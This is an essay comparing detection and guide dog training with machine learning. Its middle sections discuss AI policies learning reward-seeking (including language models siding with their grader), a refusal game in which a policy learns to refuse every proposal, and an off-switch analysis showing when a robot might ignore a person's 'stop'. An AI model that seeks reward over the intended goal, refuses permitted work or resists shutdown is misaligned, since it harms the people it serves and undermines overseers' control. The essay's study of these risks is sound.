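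A dog could miss a smell that is stronger than the one it trained on. Bhasin (2026), in *Can Concentration-varied Secondary Target Training Improve Generalisation Across Primary Target Concentrations*, a thesis at the University of Waikato, notes that people may perceive an odor as a different one when its concentration changes a hundredfold. Dogs can also miss weaker odors. Bhasin describes an experiment in which dogs trained on one concentration treated a tenth of it like clean air, although it was still well above the level that dogs can smell.

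In his own experiment, Bhasin trained three dogs to find two odors, hexanoic acid and cinnamaldehyde, each at a single concentration. A machine blew scented air into a port. The dog held its nose there for several seconds to report a target, or pressed a lever to reject the sample. Bhasin then tested two of the dogs on stronger samples without rewarding their responses. When the liquid contained 20 or 40 times as much hexanoic acid as in training, both dogs reported it more often than non-targets but less often than the trained strength. They reported undiluted cinnamaldehyde about as often as non-targets, so they did not reliably recognize it. There were few of these tests, and Bhasin could not verify the strength of the vapor that reached the dogs, so the difference between the two odors may come from how they evaporate.

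The third dog, Atlas, did not reach the probes because he did not meet the standard for rejecting unfamiliar non-targets. Bhasin suggests that Atlas may have relied too much on the specific non-targets used in his training. A dog that reports every smell except familiar non-targets can perform well in training but will wrongly report new non-targets.

Generalization can also succeed without extra training. *Range of detection and naturalistic search performance for spotted lanternfly* (Dickinson, Nita and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of volunteers' pet dogs that had learned to find the eggs of the spotted lanternfly, an invasive insect. The dogs had trained on egg masses that researchers had killed by freezing and sealed in steel mesh. During tests with hidden samples, four teams alerted at seven places where nobody had hidden one, and the researchers found natural egg masses at all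 seven. Nobody had frozen, wrapped or handled those eggs, so the dogs were unlikely to be relying on the smell of the packets or of people. However, the dogs found only about half of the hidden samples that lay within 5 meters of their route.

### Explosives in sealed parcels

A sealed parcel releases less odor than an open one, and the dog has to search it differently. If a trainer only folds a box shut, odor escapes through the top, and a dog learns to sweep its nose across the lid or punch the middle of it. A taped box leaks mostly at the seams and corners. *Sniffer dogs tested in real-world scenarios reveal need for wider access* (2025) describes a field test of 56 teams in which taped parcels were the hardest task.

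In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026) followed up with 13 certified teams. Each team searched ten taped boxes, one with 50 g of the plastic explosive C4, one with 50 g of TNT and eight with other smells. The dogs then sniffed the same explosives in plastic boxes with holes in the lids. Only two dogs recognized TNT, but all 13 recognized C4, so unfamiliarity with its smell does not explain why dogs missed C4 in the parcels.

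After extra practice with TNT, each dog worked through six rows of three parcels. The first target parcel had six slits in a top corner, the next had four and the third had two shorter ones. The handler marked the moment when the dog sniffed at the slits, typically by saying "yes" and producing a toy. With the smallest slits, the handler waited for the dog to alert. The dogs then went through the same sequence with the other explosive. Each dog trained for less than 30 minutes in total before repeating the original test.

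| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 found | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| TNT found | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| False alerts at 104 boxes without explosives | 5 | 14 |

Eight teams found more explosives than before and none found fewer. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of all eight going in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8%. The improvement was probably not luck, but the training may not have caused all of it, because there was no control group and the dogs had already taken the same test once. In the earlier field test, detection in taped boxes rose from 5% on the first day to 67% on the second, which suggests that experience with the boxes helps a great deal by itself.

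The dogs also alerted more often after training (30 times, up from 12), so they may have become more willing to report a target as well as better at finding one. The tests were single-blind, and nobody checked whether the improvement lasted.

The poor results with TNT may have a simpler cause, since handlers told the researchers they had little access to it. Animals of other species form a "search image" of prey they meet often, and *Formation of an olfactory search image for explosives odours in sniffer dogs* (2005) reports something similar in dogs. The dogs found more of the TNT after trials in which it had been common relative to other explosives, and less after trials in which it had been scarce. Their detection of C4 and another explosive, PETN, did not depend on how common these had been.

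### Remembering samples instead of the disease

Patient samples are hard to get, so trainers of medical detection dogs may reuse them. But each person's urine or breath has its own smell, so a dog given a treat for choosing a certain patient's sample can simply remember that sample.

In 2014 Kimberley Elliker and colleagues reported trying to train ten dogs to find prostate cancer in urine, using samples from 50 patients and 67 other people. Two of the dogs learned to choose the cancer samples in training. In double-blind tests with new samples, a quarter of them from patients, these two dogs found 13% and 25% of the cancer samples, no better than chance. The researchers concluded that dogs may be able to memorize a large number of individual samples without learning what the cancer samples have in common.

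This may help explain why some cancer studies report excellent results and others report failure. Goldblatt (2015), in *The problem of inconsistent results in dog work*, used cancer detection as a main example and also pointed to differences in method. The best safeguard is to train on many patients and test only on people whose samples the dog has never smelled. In 2025, Nicola Rooney and colleagues reported on two dogs trained on about 200 skin swabs to detect Parkinson's disease. In a double-blind test with 40 patients and 60 other people, the dogs identified 70% and 80% of the patients and correctly ignored 90% and 98% of the others.

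AI policies memorize too. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train a policy on one set and test it on another. Policies trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and a small gap remained even after training on 16,000. An engineer can solve this by generating a new level for every attempt, but an animal trainer has a limited number of patients to work with.

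### Randomizing a simulator

A robot that trained in a simulator has to cope with a new place and new versions of everything in it, because no simulator reproduces friction, weight and light exactly. In domain randomization, the designer draws new values for these properties in each practice run. The policy π then learns to maximize its average return over all the draws:

J(π) = E[G(π, ξ)]

Here ξ (xi) is one set of values, such as a slippery floor and a heavy load. As before, G is the return and E is the average.

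Suppose a robot can learn one of two walking rules. The first always pushes off with the same force, and it scores 10 on the floor it suits and 2 on any other. The second adjusts when a foot slips and scores 8 on every floor. The first rule scores higher if the robot practices only on that rule's best floor. But if the robot practices equally on that floor and four others, the first rule averages (10 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 3.6, while the second still averages 8.

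OpenAI tested this in 2018 with a robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of target positions. Policies trained in a randomized simulator completed a median of 13 turns in a row on the real hand, compared with 0 for policies trained without randomization. But the randomized training took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three years without randomization. Faster simulators have since made randomized training much quicker. In December 2025, Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, then ran them on real robots. The training included varying physical properties, rough ground and random pushes.

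Practice with real robots is still expensive, so it matters how engineers use it. Fanqi Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of different places and objects in the training data mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. Once each place or object had enough demonstrations, adding more helped little. With enough variety, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places with new objects. They learned by imitating people, not from reward, but the finding matches the usual advice that dog trainers practice a little in many places.

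### Keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong thing

A policy can also keep its skills in a new situation while its behavior leads efficiently to a result other than the one the designer rewarded. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, though the term does not require that the policy wants anything.

The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained a policy on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The policy still avoided monsters and pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training on a huge number of levels didn't prevent this, because "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward in all of them. When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the policy made the mistake much less often.

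In another game, a policy had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good rule. When there were many keys and few chests, the policy kept collecting keys it could not use.

A dog could fail in a similar way by learning to search well for anything a person has recently buried. Planted training samples cannot reveal this failure because a person buried all of them, so the natural egg masses in the lanternfly study are especially useful evidence.

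In 2025 Quentin Delfosse and colleagues changed old Atari games in ways that should have made them easier, or at least no harder. Trained policies' scores often collapsed, while people adapted easily. In *Pong*, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so a policy can use the paddle to judge where the ball is. When the opponent stood still after hitting the ball, policies that relied on its paddle began to miss.

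The order of training matters as well. Researchers trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 altered environments. They found that conspicuous features had the most influence on what the agents pursued, but that goals learned early could persist and affect later learning. A trainer who plans to correct a dog's bad habit in a later lesson may face a similar problem, although the experiments do not show that dogs and networks retain habits for the same reason.

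### Choosing what to vary

CoinRun suggests that designers who vary the training conditions have to include cases in which the intended rule and a tempting wrong one lead to different actions. Random variation may produce too few. Suppose one level in 10,000 has the coin away from the far right, and a policy that always runs right earns 10 on every other level and 0 on that one. It loses only 10 / 10,000 = 0.001 points per level on average, so there is almost no pressure to correct it.

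In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a solution based on *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the policy gets. The policy's regret is 0 on the ordinary levels and 10 on the unusual one, so a program that looks for levels with high regret will choose the unusual one repeatedly. In simple games, such methods prevented goal misgeneralization more reliably than random practice when informative levels were rare, though they did not always succeed.

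Dog trainers can do this by hand if they can guess which wrong rule the dog might be following. A trainer who suspects a dog is responding to disturbed soil can dig empty holes, as the adder researchers did. The parcel trainers did something similar when they put the slits at the corner, where a dog that only punched the middle of the lid would miss them.

### Could varied training favor reward-seeking?

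Varied training may have its own side effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will earn a reward and then doing it.

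A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each practice episode raises the weight of every strategy that would succeed in it by 1%. A local skill that works in one environment starts with a weight of 1, while a general strategy that works in all of them starts with only 0.001. The 1,000 episodes are divided equally among the environments.

| Environments | Episodes in each | Final weight of each local skill | Final weight of the general strategy |
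|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,959 | 21 |
| 2 | 500 | 145 | 21 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 21 |

Every episode strengthens the general strategy, while only some episodes strengthen any given local skill. With ten environments, the general strategy overtakes the local skills despite its late start. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, similarly finds that reward-seeking comes to dominate if there is enough variety, and that the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs.

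However, the argument applies to more than reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works in many environments. The rule that the designer wants may be just as general, and *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests using this to select for good traits. The same post also points out that a learner that can easily tell the environments apart can learn a separate policy for each and switch between them, instead of learning one general rule.

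Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasizes that the starting point matters too. In the calculation above, a strategy with a starting weight of 0 stays at 0 however varied the training is. A language model may already have been trained on text about rewards and graders before reward training begins. A walking policy that receives only joint angles has no information about how its reward is calculated, so it is hard to see how it could begin to reason about that calculation. It could still learn a general shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw that every simulated floor shares.

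Evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of training and taught them what the model's grader liked and what others wanted. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026) tried this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Neither study tested the prediction directly, because both compared models by how much training they had received, not by how varied that training was.

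A dog already wants food, so the comparable question is whether varied training favors a general way of getting it, such as watching the handler. The horse Clever Hans fits this pattern, because his owner asked him about arithmetic, words and the time, and watching the questioner worked for all of them. But no second horse practiced only arithmetic, so no one can say whether the variety made Hans more likely to watch people.

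The closest recent evidence comes from dogs that follow a particular person's trail. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* suggests that when the scent is weak or ambiguous, more training may make dogs rely more on stable cues such as the setting or the handler. This is an interpretation, since the study found no systematic effect of training experience. The dogs on paths A and B searched on one path and lost interest on the other, behaving more like a learner that switches between policies.

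An experiment could test whether varying the odors and rooms in training makes dogs rely more on cues from the handler, who stays the same. Two groups would get the same number of trials with the same handler, one with a single odor in a single room and the other with many odors in many rooms. The handler would then pause beside empty boxes. If the second group gave more false alerts there, variety would have strengthened the dogs' reliance on the handler. Until someone tries this, a trainer who varies the rooms and odors has good reason to vary the handler too.

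## Teaching an animal to refuse an unsafe command

Varied training helps a dog obey a command in more places, but a guide dog must also learn when not to obey. If its handler says "forward" while a car is turning into the crossing, the dog has to stay on the curb. Guide dog schools call this *intelligent disobedience*.

### Who decides what

A guide dog's handler has to know the route. In *Four Ways to Walk a Dog, part 3*, a 1986 report from The Seeing Eye, the journalist Michael Lenehan writes that the dogs do not usually respond to destination commands such as "library". The handler tells the dog to go left, right or forward at every intersection. The dogs don't read traffic lights either, so the handler lines up with the crossing and judges by ear when to go. Guide Dogs for the Blind advises handlers at a stop sign to cross when they hear no traffic near the intersection. A less safe option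 is to cross as the nearest cars on the parallel street pull away after stopping.

The dog then leads the handler to the opposite curb and watches for dangers the handler could not hear or predict, such as a driver turning right on a red light. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) makes the handler responsible for judging whether it is safe to enter the street, and the dog responsible for evading any moving car that threatens the team. The dog's refusal is therefore a backup for when the handler or a driver has made a mistake.

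The dog also steers around obstacles, but it does not choose a new route. If a barrier blocks the whole sidewalk, Guide Dogs for the Blind wants the dog to lead the handler up to it, so that the handler can touch it and decide what to do. If the dog changed the route on its own, the handler could get lost.

### From correction to reward

Trainers teach refusal only after the dog reliably obeys "forward". They used to teach it largely by making hazards unpleasant. According to Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, trainers in the 1990s rapped on obstacles with a cane to alarm dogs, and walked them into moving cars.

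Pete Jackson, a trainer at The Seeing Eye, showed Lenehan how he taught a dog to leave room for a person. If the dog passed too close to a streetlight, Jackson deliberately walked into the pole, shouted "Pfui!" (the school's reprimand) and stumbled about as if hurt. He then backed up, let the dog calm down and tried again. In the 1930s, the school's instructors had to stumble off any curb the dog missed. If they had slowed in time, the dog might have learned to stop when the tension in the harness changed, a cue a blind handler would not give.

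In the reward-based method that Whole Dog Journal describes, the trainer stands with the dog in front of a barrier, ditch or low branch and says "forward". Before the dog can take a step, the trainer clicks and gives it a treat. The trainer then touches the obstacle and encourages the dog to find a way around. Once the dog reliably ignores "forward" in front of obstacles, the trainer moves on to narrow gaps and eventually to traffic.

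Guide Dogs for the Blind adopted clicker training in 2006. Michele Pouliot, who led the change, says in *The Dynamics of Being a Changemaker* (2013) that the old program produced safe guides but rarely succeeded with sensitive dogs, though these dogs suited the school's aging clients. The dogs now learn to take their food without leaving the guiding position, since a dog that turned around for a treat would disorient a blind handler.

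Whole Dog Journal also reports that dropout rates fell sharply after schools switched to rewards, but it gives no figures, and the schools were also improving their breeding. Lenehan's report suggests how harsh correction could keep a dog from refusing a command. One of Jackson's dogs, Mickey, would step into the street the instant he heard "forward", then stop and look around in a panic. Jackson thought Mickey was too afraid of him to check the street first. He also said a group of dogs he had trained with less force were slower to learn to fetch but quicker to learn guide work. That was one trainer's impression of eight dogs, with no comparison group.

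### Branches, platform edges and cars

Dogs learn that they are "as wide and tall as the handler" so that they avoid low branches, according to The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024). Lenehan watched a dog named Zoe stop where branches hung over the sidewalk. When Jackson encouraged her to go on, she hesitated, then led him along the far edge of the sidewalk, away from the tree. Jackson would also have accepted a simple stop, because a handler can find a branch by waving a hand in the air.

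*Phase 6* (2015), an outline of guide dog training posted by puppy raisers, describes dogs learning to avoid drop-offs that mimic a train platform, then practicing at stations when no train is there. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* uses stepping off an empty subway platform as an example of a command a dog must refuse. A dog may also have to act without a command. In *Guide dog training explained by Nikki Wentz of Guiding Eyes*, Wentz says a dog will stop or even turn away if its handler gets too close to the edge.

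Self-preservation probably helps a dog refuse to step off an edge, since the dog would fall too. It helps less with cars, since untrained dogs show little aversion to moving cars, perhaps because their puppy raisers took them on enjoyable drives. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Focus on the Phases* (2023) describes how staff drive cars out in front of the dog on planned routes. The instructor teaches the dog to stop at a safe distance and then wait, back up or speed ahead, depending on what the car does.

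New handlers also go through staged encounters. In *Traffic*, Hingson describes a walk with his guide dog Africa during which a staff member blocked their path with a car in a driveway. Africa stopped a few feet short, and Hingson told her to move up to the car so he could confirm what it was.

Pilot Dogs asks handlers to keep practicing, preferably once on every walk. At a quiet side road, the handler waits for a car to approach from the left in the near lane. Just before it passes in front of the team, the handler says "forward" in an ordinary voice but leaves out the usual hand signal, because the signal might make the driver stop. The dog should stay put, and the handler praises it gently if it does. If it starts to move, the handler pulls back on the harness and says "No, watch!" Once the car has gone, the handler listens again and gives a real command. The school forbids testing a dog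 on cars in the far lane, because that would require the handler to walk into the road.

### What has the dog learned?

Many schools describe refusal as judgment. The Israel Guide Dog Center writes of a dog that "evaluates a situation, recognizes danger, and acts decisively to protect its handler". *Inside Scoop*, from the Canadian school CNIB, calls trained dogs "decision-makers". Pilot Dogs, by contrast, tells handlers that dogs do not know vehicles can be dangerous, so nobody can guarantee a correct response.

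A simpler explanation needs only cues and rewards. "Forward" is a cue for walking, and a moving car close by is a cue for standing still. When both are present, the trainer rewards only standing still, so the dog learns to respond to the car instead of the command. The dog doesn't have to predict a collision or know that its handler cannot see. The lesson with the barrier fits this explanation well, because the dog gets its treat for not moving, whatever it expects the barrier to do.

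Whole Dog Journal argues that overhead obstacles require more of a dog, because it must consider the gap from the person's perspective. But a dog could learn from practice that stopping at gaps below a certain height earns a treat.

Handlers' stories cannot show why a dog refused a command. Eitan, a graduate of the Israeli center, told his dog Luna to cross when he heard the pedestrian signal. She refused twice, and moments later a motorcycle ran the red light. Luna may have worked out that the motorcycle would not stop, or she may have reacted to something loud and fast coming closer. People are also more likely to retell a refusal when a near miss follows it.

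Better tests would separate the danger from the cues used in training:

- **A different handler.** Pair the dog with someone much taller than its instructor, and hang a soft bar at a height that cleared the instructor but would hit the new person. A dog that considers its handler's height should stop the first time. A dog that has learned a fixed height should walk on.
- **A car that cannot reach the team.** Drive a car past behind a sturdy, see-through fence, then at the same speed and distance without the fence. A dog that predicts collisions should treat the two differently.
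- **Equal arrival times.** A car 30 meters away at 10 meters per second and a car 6 meters away at 2 meters per second would both arrive in three seconds. A dog that judges arrival times should refuse for both, while one that responds to nearness may refuse only for the slow car. (Anyone running this test would need the cars to turn off before they reached the crossing.)

Only the first few trials would count, because the dog would soon learn from the results. The instructor would also need a blindfold, which The Seeing Eye already uses in its tests to prevent unconscious cues.

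The evidence so far favors the simpler explanation, at least for cars. In observations of guide dogs in Japan, even dogs with traffic training responded only when a car came within about a meter, and they responded more slowly when concentrating on a curb or an obstacle. A car at 30 kilometers per hour covers a meter in about an eighth of a second, so a dog that waited that long could do little about a fast one. Zoe's detour was more flexible, but she had practiced both stopping and steering around things. A school should therefore expect a dog to refuse reliably only at hazards that resemble those it trained with.

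### How refusals fail

Dogs miss hazards, and Pilot Dogs warns that it is unreasonable to expect a dog to assess traffic accurately. It says a dog provides some protection only where traffic is light and there are few distractions. A dog's skills can also change with experience. A dog that moves from the country to a city may be out of practice, while dogs in gridlocked cities often get closer to slow cars than they did in class.

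Quiet vehicles mainly affect the handler's part of the job. A handler who cannot hear a hybrid car may tell the dog to cross in front of it, leaving the dog as the only protection. The final traffic test at Guide Dogs for the Blind includes an electric vehicle that pulls out in front of the team from various directions. In The Day's *Guide dogs deal with more distractions than ever*, Watkins, the school's chief executive and a handler, says his dog will not go if an electric car is crossing. In its lecture on street crossings, the school advises handlers to listen again before repeating the command if the dog hesitates.

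A dog can also refuse when there is no danger. Pilot Dogs warns that the traffic drill can make a dog so wary of traffic that it begins to "stick" at curbs, and tells handlers to stop the drill for a few days if this happens. Each drill rewards the dog for ignoring "forward", so it may weaken the dog's response to that command as well as strengthen the refusal. Needless refusals also give the handler a reason to doubt later ones.

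Finally, some handlers override their dogs by stepping off the curb as they say "forward" or by pushing the dog ahead with the harness, which gives it no time to look. According to Pilot Dogs, the dog then learns that the handler wants instant obedience, and its traffic responses can easily break down. The Israel Guide Dog Center teaches handlers not to insist when a dog refuses, and Watkins says he follows his dog.

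A dog's refusal may be hard to accept for handlers who also value quick obedience. Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead* summarizes interviews with 63 British handlers, for whom safe behavior in traffic was the most important positive trait. They also valued dogs that obeyed a command the first time. Correct refusals gave them more confidence. Neither the interviews nor the schools' accounts show how often dogs fail to refuse an unsafe command, so a new handler cannot tell from them how much protection to expect.

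### A robot that refuses

In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) challenged researchers to build a robot that could match or surpass a guide dog. They estimated that only about 2% of blind people work with a guide dog, and that each dog costs more than $50,000 to breed, raise, train and place. The robot would need to physically hold its handler back, since a phone or a talking cane can only warn them.

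They divide a refusal into five steps. Suppose the handler says "hop up", a command that urges a stalled dog onward, while a car is approaching:

1. The robot has standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, such as reaching a shop across the road.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get there, for example by this crossing and not the next one.
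4. It checks the command against its standing objectives and finds a conflict.
5. It resolves the conflict by waiting, leading the way to another crossing, or ignoring the command altogether.

Mirsky and Stone do not consider it intelligent disobedience when a smart wheelchair only refuses to hit walls, because it does not reason about its user's goal. By that standard, a dog that has only learned to stop for nearby cars would not qualify either. A robot with the same rule could still prevent an accident, but it could not suggest another route to the user's destination.

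Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, turn the problem into a game that researchers can use to train a policy. At each step, a human leader proposes an action and a robot follower obeys or refuses. A refusal leaves both where they are. The leader can recognize an action that reaches the goal but cannot tell other harmless actions from harmful ones, while the follower can. The follower's rewards are:

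| The proposed action is | Follower obeys | Follower refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −1 | +1 |
| Harmless | 0 | −1 |

In a one-step game, the follower does best by refusing harmful actions and obeying the rest. It needs no reward for reaching the goal, so the designer doesn't have to tell it what the goal is. Longer games can contain *safety traps*, places from which no harmless action leads to the goal. A follower in a trap can keep earning rewards forever by refusing harmful proposals, while the leader never reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky argue that if a safe route exists, a leader who anticipates the follower's choices will still reach the goal.

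A leader who makes many mistakes can create a similar problem even outside a trap. Suppose 60% of the leader's proposals at some spot are harmful, and any harmless one would put the team on a safe path to the goal. A follower that refuses only the harmful proposals earns an average of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 before the team moves on. A follower that refuses everything earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per proposal, or 4 over 20 proposals. A policy trained on these rewards could therefore learn never to move. If correct refusals earned 0 instead of 1, refusing everything would lose 0.4 per proposal, so the incentive would disappear. Dog trainers do reward refusals, but they stage most of the hazards and can stop when the dog starts refusing to move.

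Experiments with physical robots have made more progress on guiding than on refusing. *GuideNav* (Hwang, Giudice and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that follows routes using only cameras. It guided blind and low-vision people over distances on the order of a kilometer, and they responded positively. With a guide dog, however, the handler is the one who remembers the route. *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* (2023) reports that a blindfolded person steered a robot by tugging on it, but leaves the refusal of unsafe directions to future work.

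Other researchers study refusal without a guide robot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares trained policies with simple rules, such as obeying every command or refusing whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. People also rate how a robot responds when a supervisor asks it to lift an overloaded crate. The robot can lift it, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. The ratings cover trust and blame as well as safety, because people may switch off or work around a robot whose refusals they resent.

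### Refusing a command and accepting a correction

A robot that is allowed to refuse the command "forward" must still stop when someone tells it to. This is difficult because the person giving either command could be wrong.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always allows a good plan and stops a bad one, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is the best choice here because the person can tell better than the robot whether the plan is good.

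This argument weakens when people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth:

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

Once *e* exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring the person. A handler who cannot see or hear an approaching car is likely to be wrong about it, so the dog should refuse the command. But a robot that concluded from this that its handler is generally unreliable would also have a reason to ignore "stop".

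Even without any such reasoning, a robot that loses some of its reward when people stop it may learn to avoid the places where they do. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that this depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, bases its updates on the best next action available rather than the one the robot takes, so under certain conditions interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns. Some other algorithms must be modified to achieve this.

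Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose rules for when a user should have the last word:

| Reason for the refusal | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
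| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

A user who overrides a refusal would need authorization and would have to accept liability. But the researchers' example of a guide robot does not fit the table well. The robot refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, and the researchers argue that the user should not be able to overrule it, although the main danger is to the user. Both positions are reasonable, because a handler who repeats "forward" may have accepted the risk or may not know about the car. The robot has to treat these cases differently.

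Slavkovik and colleagues also want a machine to justify every refusal. A dog cannot explain a refusal, but its handler can often find the reason by touching the branch or feeling for the edge with a foot.

### Why a dog's refusals stay narrow

When a guide dog refuses a command, it is usually refusing to move and rarely refusing to stop. If a handler says "forward" and then realizes that the traffic is against them, Guide Dogs for the Blind advises halting the dog and praising it heartily. The dog refuses only for a few kinds of physical hazard, and the handler chooses the destination. When the dog stops, the handler can investigate and decide what to do.

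Trainers also separate obedience from refusal. Jackson gave each dog a daily obedience session, away from any guide work, in which it had to do everything he asked. Lenehan explains that the dog learns to follow when on the leash and to lead when in harness. A handler can therefore take back control by dropping the harness handle and holding only the leash.

A robot's designer could copy much of this by letting the policy block "forward" but never "stop", and by putting the stop switch in a separate circuit that the policy cannot affect. This would work well at a curb, because standing still there is nearly always safe. Stopping is less safe in the middle of a street, where Guide Dogs for the Blind tells handlers who have taken more than a couple of strides to keep going. A car on a highway or a robot lifting a patient may also cause harm by stopping suddenly. For these cases, the designer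 would have to plan a safe way to stop in each situation or let the policy decide when to ignore the switch.

Varied work also makes it hard to list every hazard in advance. Slavkovik and colleagues note that a fixed list of commands to refuse is simple but not robust, and suggest that a machine could instead learn when to consider refusing. A learned rule can fail the way the CoinRun policy did when it ran to the right instead of to the coin. If all the unsafe commands in training came from beginners, the policy might learn to refuse beginners, even when one tells it to stop. The designer would have to include safe commands from beginners and unsafe ones from experts, and reward the policy for obeying a stop command from anyone.

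Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, recommends starting with fully cooperative jobs such as guiding, setting clear limits on when a machine may act on its own, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers. She also warns that people could get around a machine's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey. In one of her examples, a more autonomous warehouse robot disobeys by breaking through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If a guide dog reacts to a false alarm, the team may only have to wait at the curb a little longer, but a false alarm in the warehouse would lead the robot to carry explosives out among people unnecessarily.

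## Keeping performance when targets are rare

A detection dog may search for weeks without finding anything, and its training rarely prepares it for this. *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, by DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues, cites a survey of 38 professional handlers. In a typical training session, 75% ran at most one blank search (a search with no target), and 13% never ran any. Their dogs learn to expect a find soon after they start searching, which almost never happens where they work.

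### Which part of the job fades

In the chain of behaviors described earlier, the smell of the target rewards searching, and the ball or treat rewards the alert. Where there are no targets, searching goes unrewarded and should undergo extinction. The alert should survive, because the dog has been rewarded every time it alerted to a target.

Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues tested this in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*, the first of three Texas Tech University studies published in 2023. They trained 18 shelter and rescue dogs to find smokeless powder, an ammunition propellant, at a panel with three holes. A dog reported the powder by holding its nose in the right hole for four seconds, and a machine then gave it a treat. If there was no powder, the dog had to check all three holes and leave, but got no treat for this. A dog that did neither within 45 seconds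 "timed out".

The dogs did 40 trials a day in each of two nearly identical rooms. At first, 90% of the trials in both rooms included powder. The researchers then cut this to 10% for five days in one room, which represented the workplace, and kept it at 90% in the other.

| Measure | Training room (90% targets) | Work room (10% targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 94% | 47% |
| Trials that timed out | 3% | 53% |
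| Trials with a false alert | 3% | 13% |
| Time before the first sniff | 8 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Targets reported once the dog had sniffed them | 98% | 98% |

As the last row shows, the dogs still recognized the powder and alerted to it. They missed targets because they had stopped checking the holes. In the first session with few targets, 17 of the 18 dogs fell below the 85% accuracy that training had required. When the researchers brought back the targets, every dog recovered within one session.

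The dogs also had a full, well-rewarded session in the training room every day, but this did not keep them searching next door. Refresher training at a training center may therefore do little to keep a dog searching at an airport, and a handler who watches the dog only in training could miss the problem.

### Planted targets

The most direct remedy is to hide targets at the workplace for the dog to find. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Porritt and colleagues in which one group of dogs searched an area 36 times without finding anything. Two other groups always found a target there, either an explosive or a harmless scent. When the researchers then hid explosives in the area, half the dogs with no earlier finds missed them. These dogs needed six searches with planted explosives to catch up. The dogs that had been finding the harmless scent did as well as those that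 had been finding explosives, so a team can keep its dogs interested without bringing explosives into a terminal.

Hiding even a harmless sample takes staff time and may worry the public, and some private venues forbid it (DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues, *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II*). The person who hides it can easily leave other smells with it (Edwards, Giezen and Browne, 2022, *Influences of Indication Response Requirement and Target Prevalence on Dogs’ Performance*). Waggoner (2017), in *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*, raises the concern that a dog that keeps finding one harmless scent might begin to ignore the explosives. Porritt's dogs did not begin to ignore them, but they had trained this way for only about six weeks.

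It is probably easier to keep a dog searching than to get it searching again. The dogs on path B, described earlier, did not regain their normal motivation in 12 sessions that each included an explosive, while the Texas Tech dogs recovered at once. But the Texas Tech dogs had spent only five days with few targets, and during those days they could still find up to four a day.

### Two remedies that failed

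Some handlers give a dog a toy break during a long search, whether or not it has found anything. The Texas Tech researchers tried something similar in their second study, with the same 18 dogs. Nine got free food after about two-thirds of the trials in the work room, whatever they had done, and the other nine got food only for finding powder.

The free food did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 51% with it and 43% without. Timeouts fell from 49% of trials to 23%, but false alerts rose from 8% to 26%. Neither change was quite statistically significant, though both are plausible. Food given just after a false alert rewards the dog for it. The first three dogs got the food as soon as a trial ended, and they gave false alerts on 50% of trials. The researchers then added a five-second delay for the other six dogs, which gave false alerts on 19% of trials.

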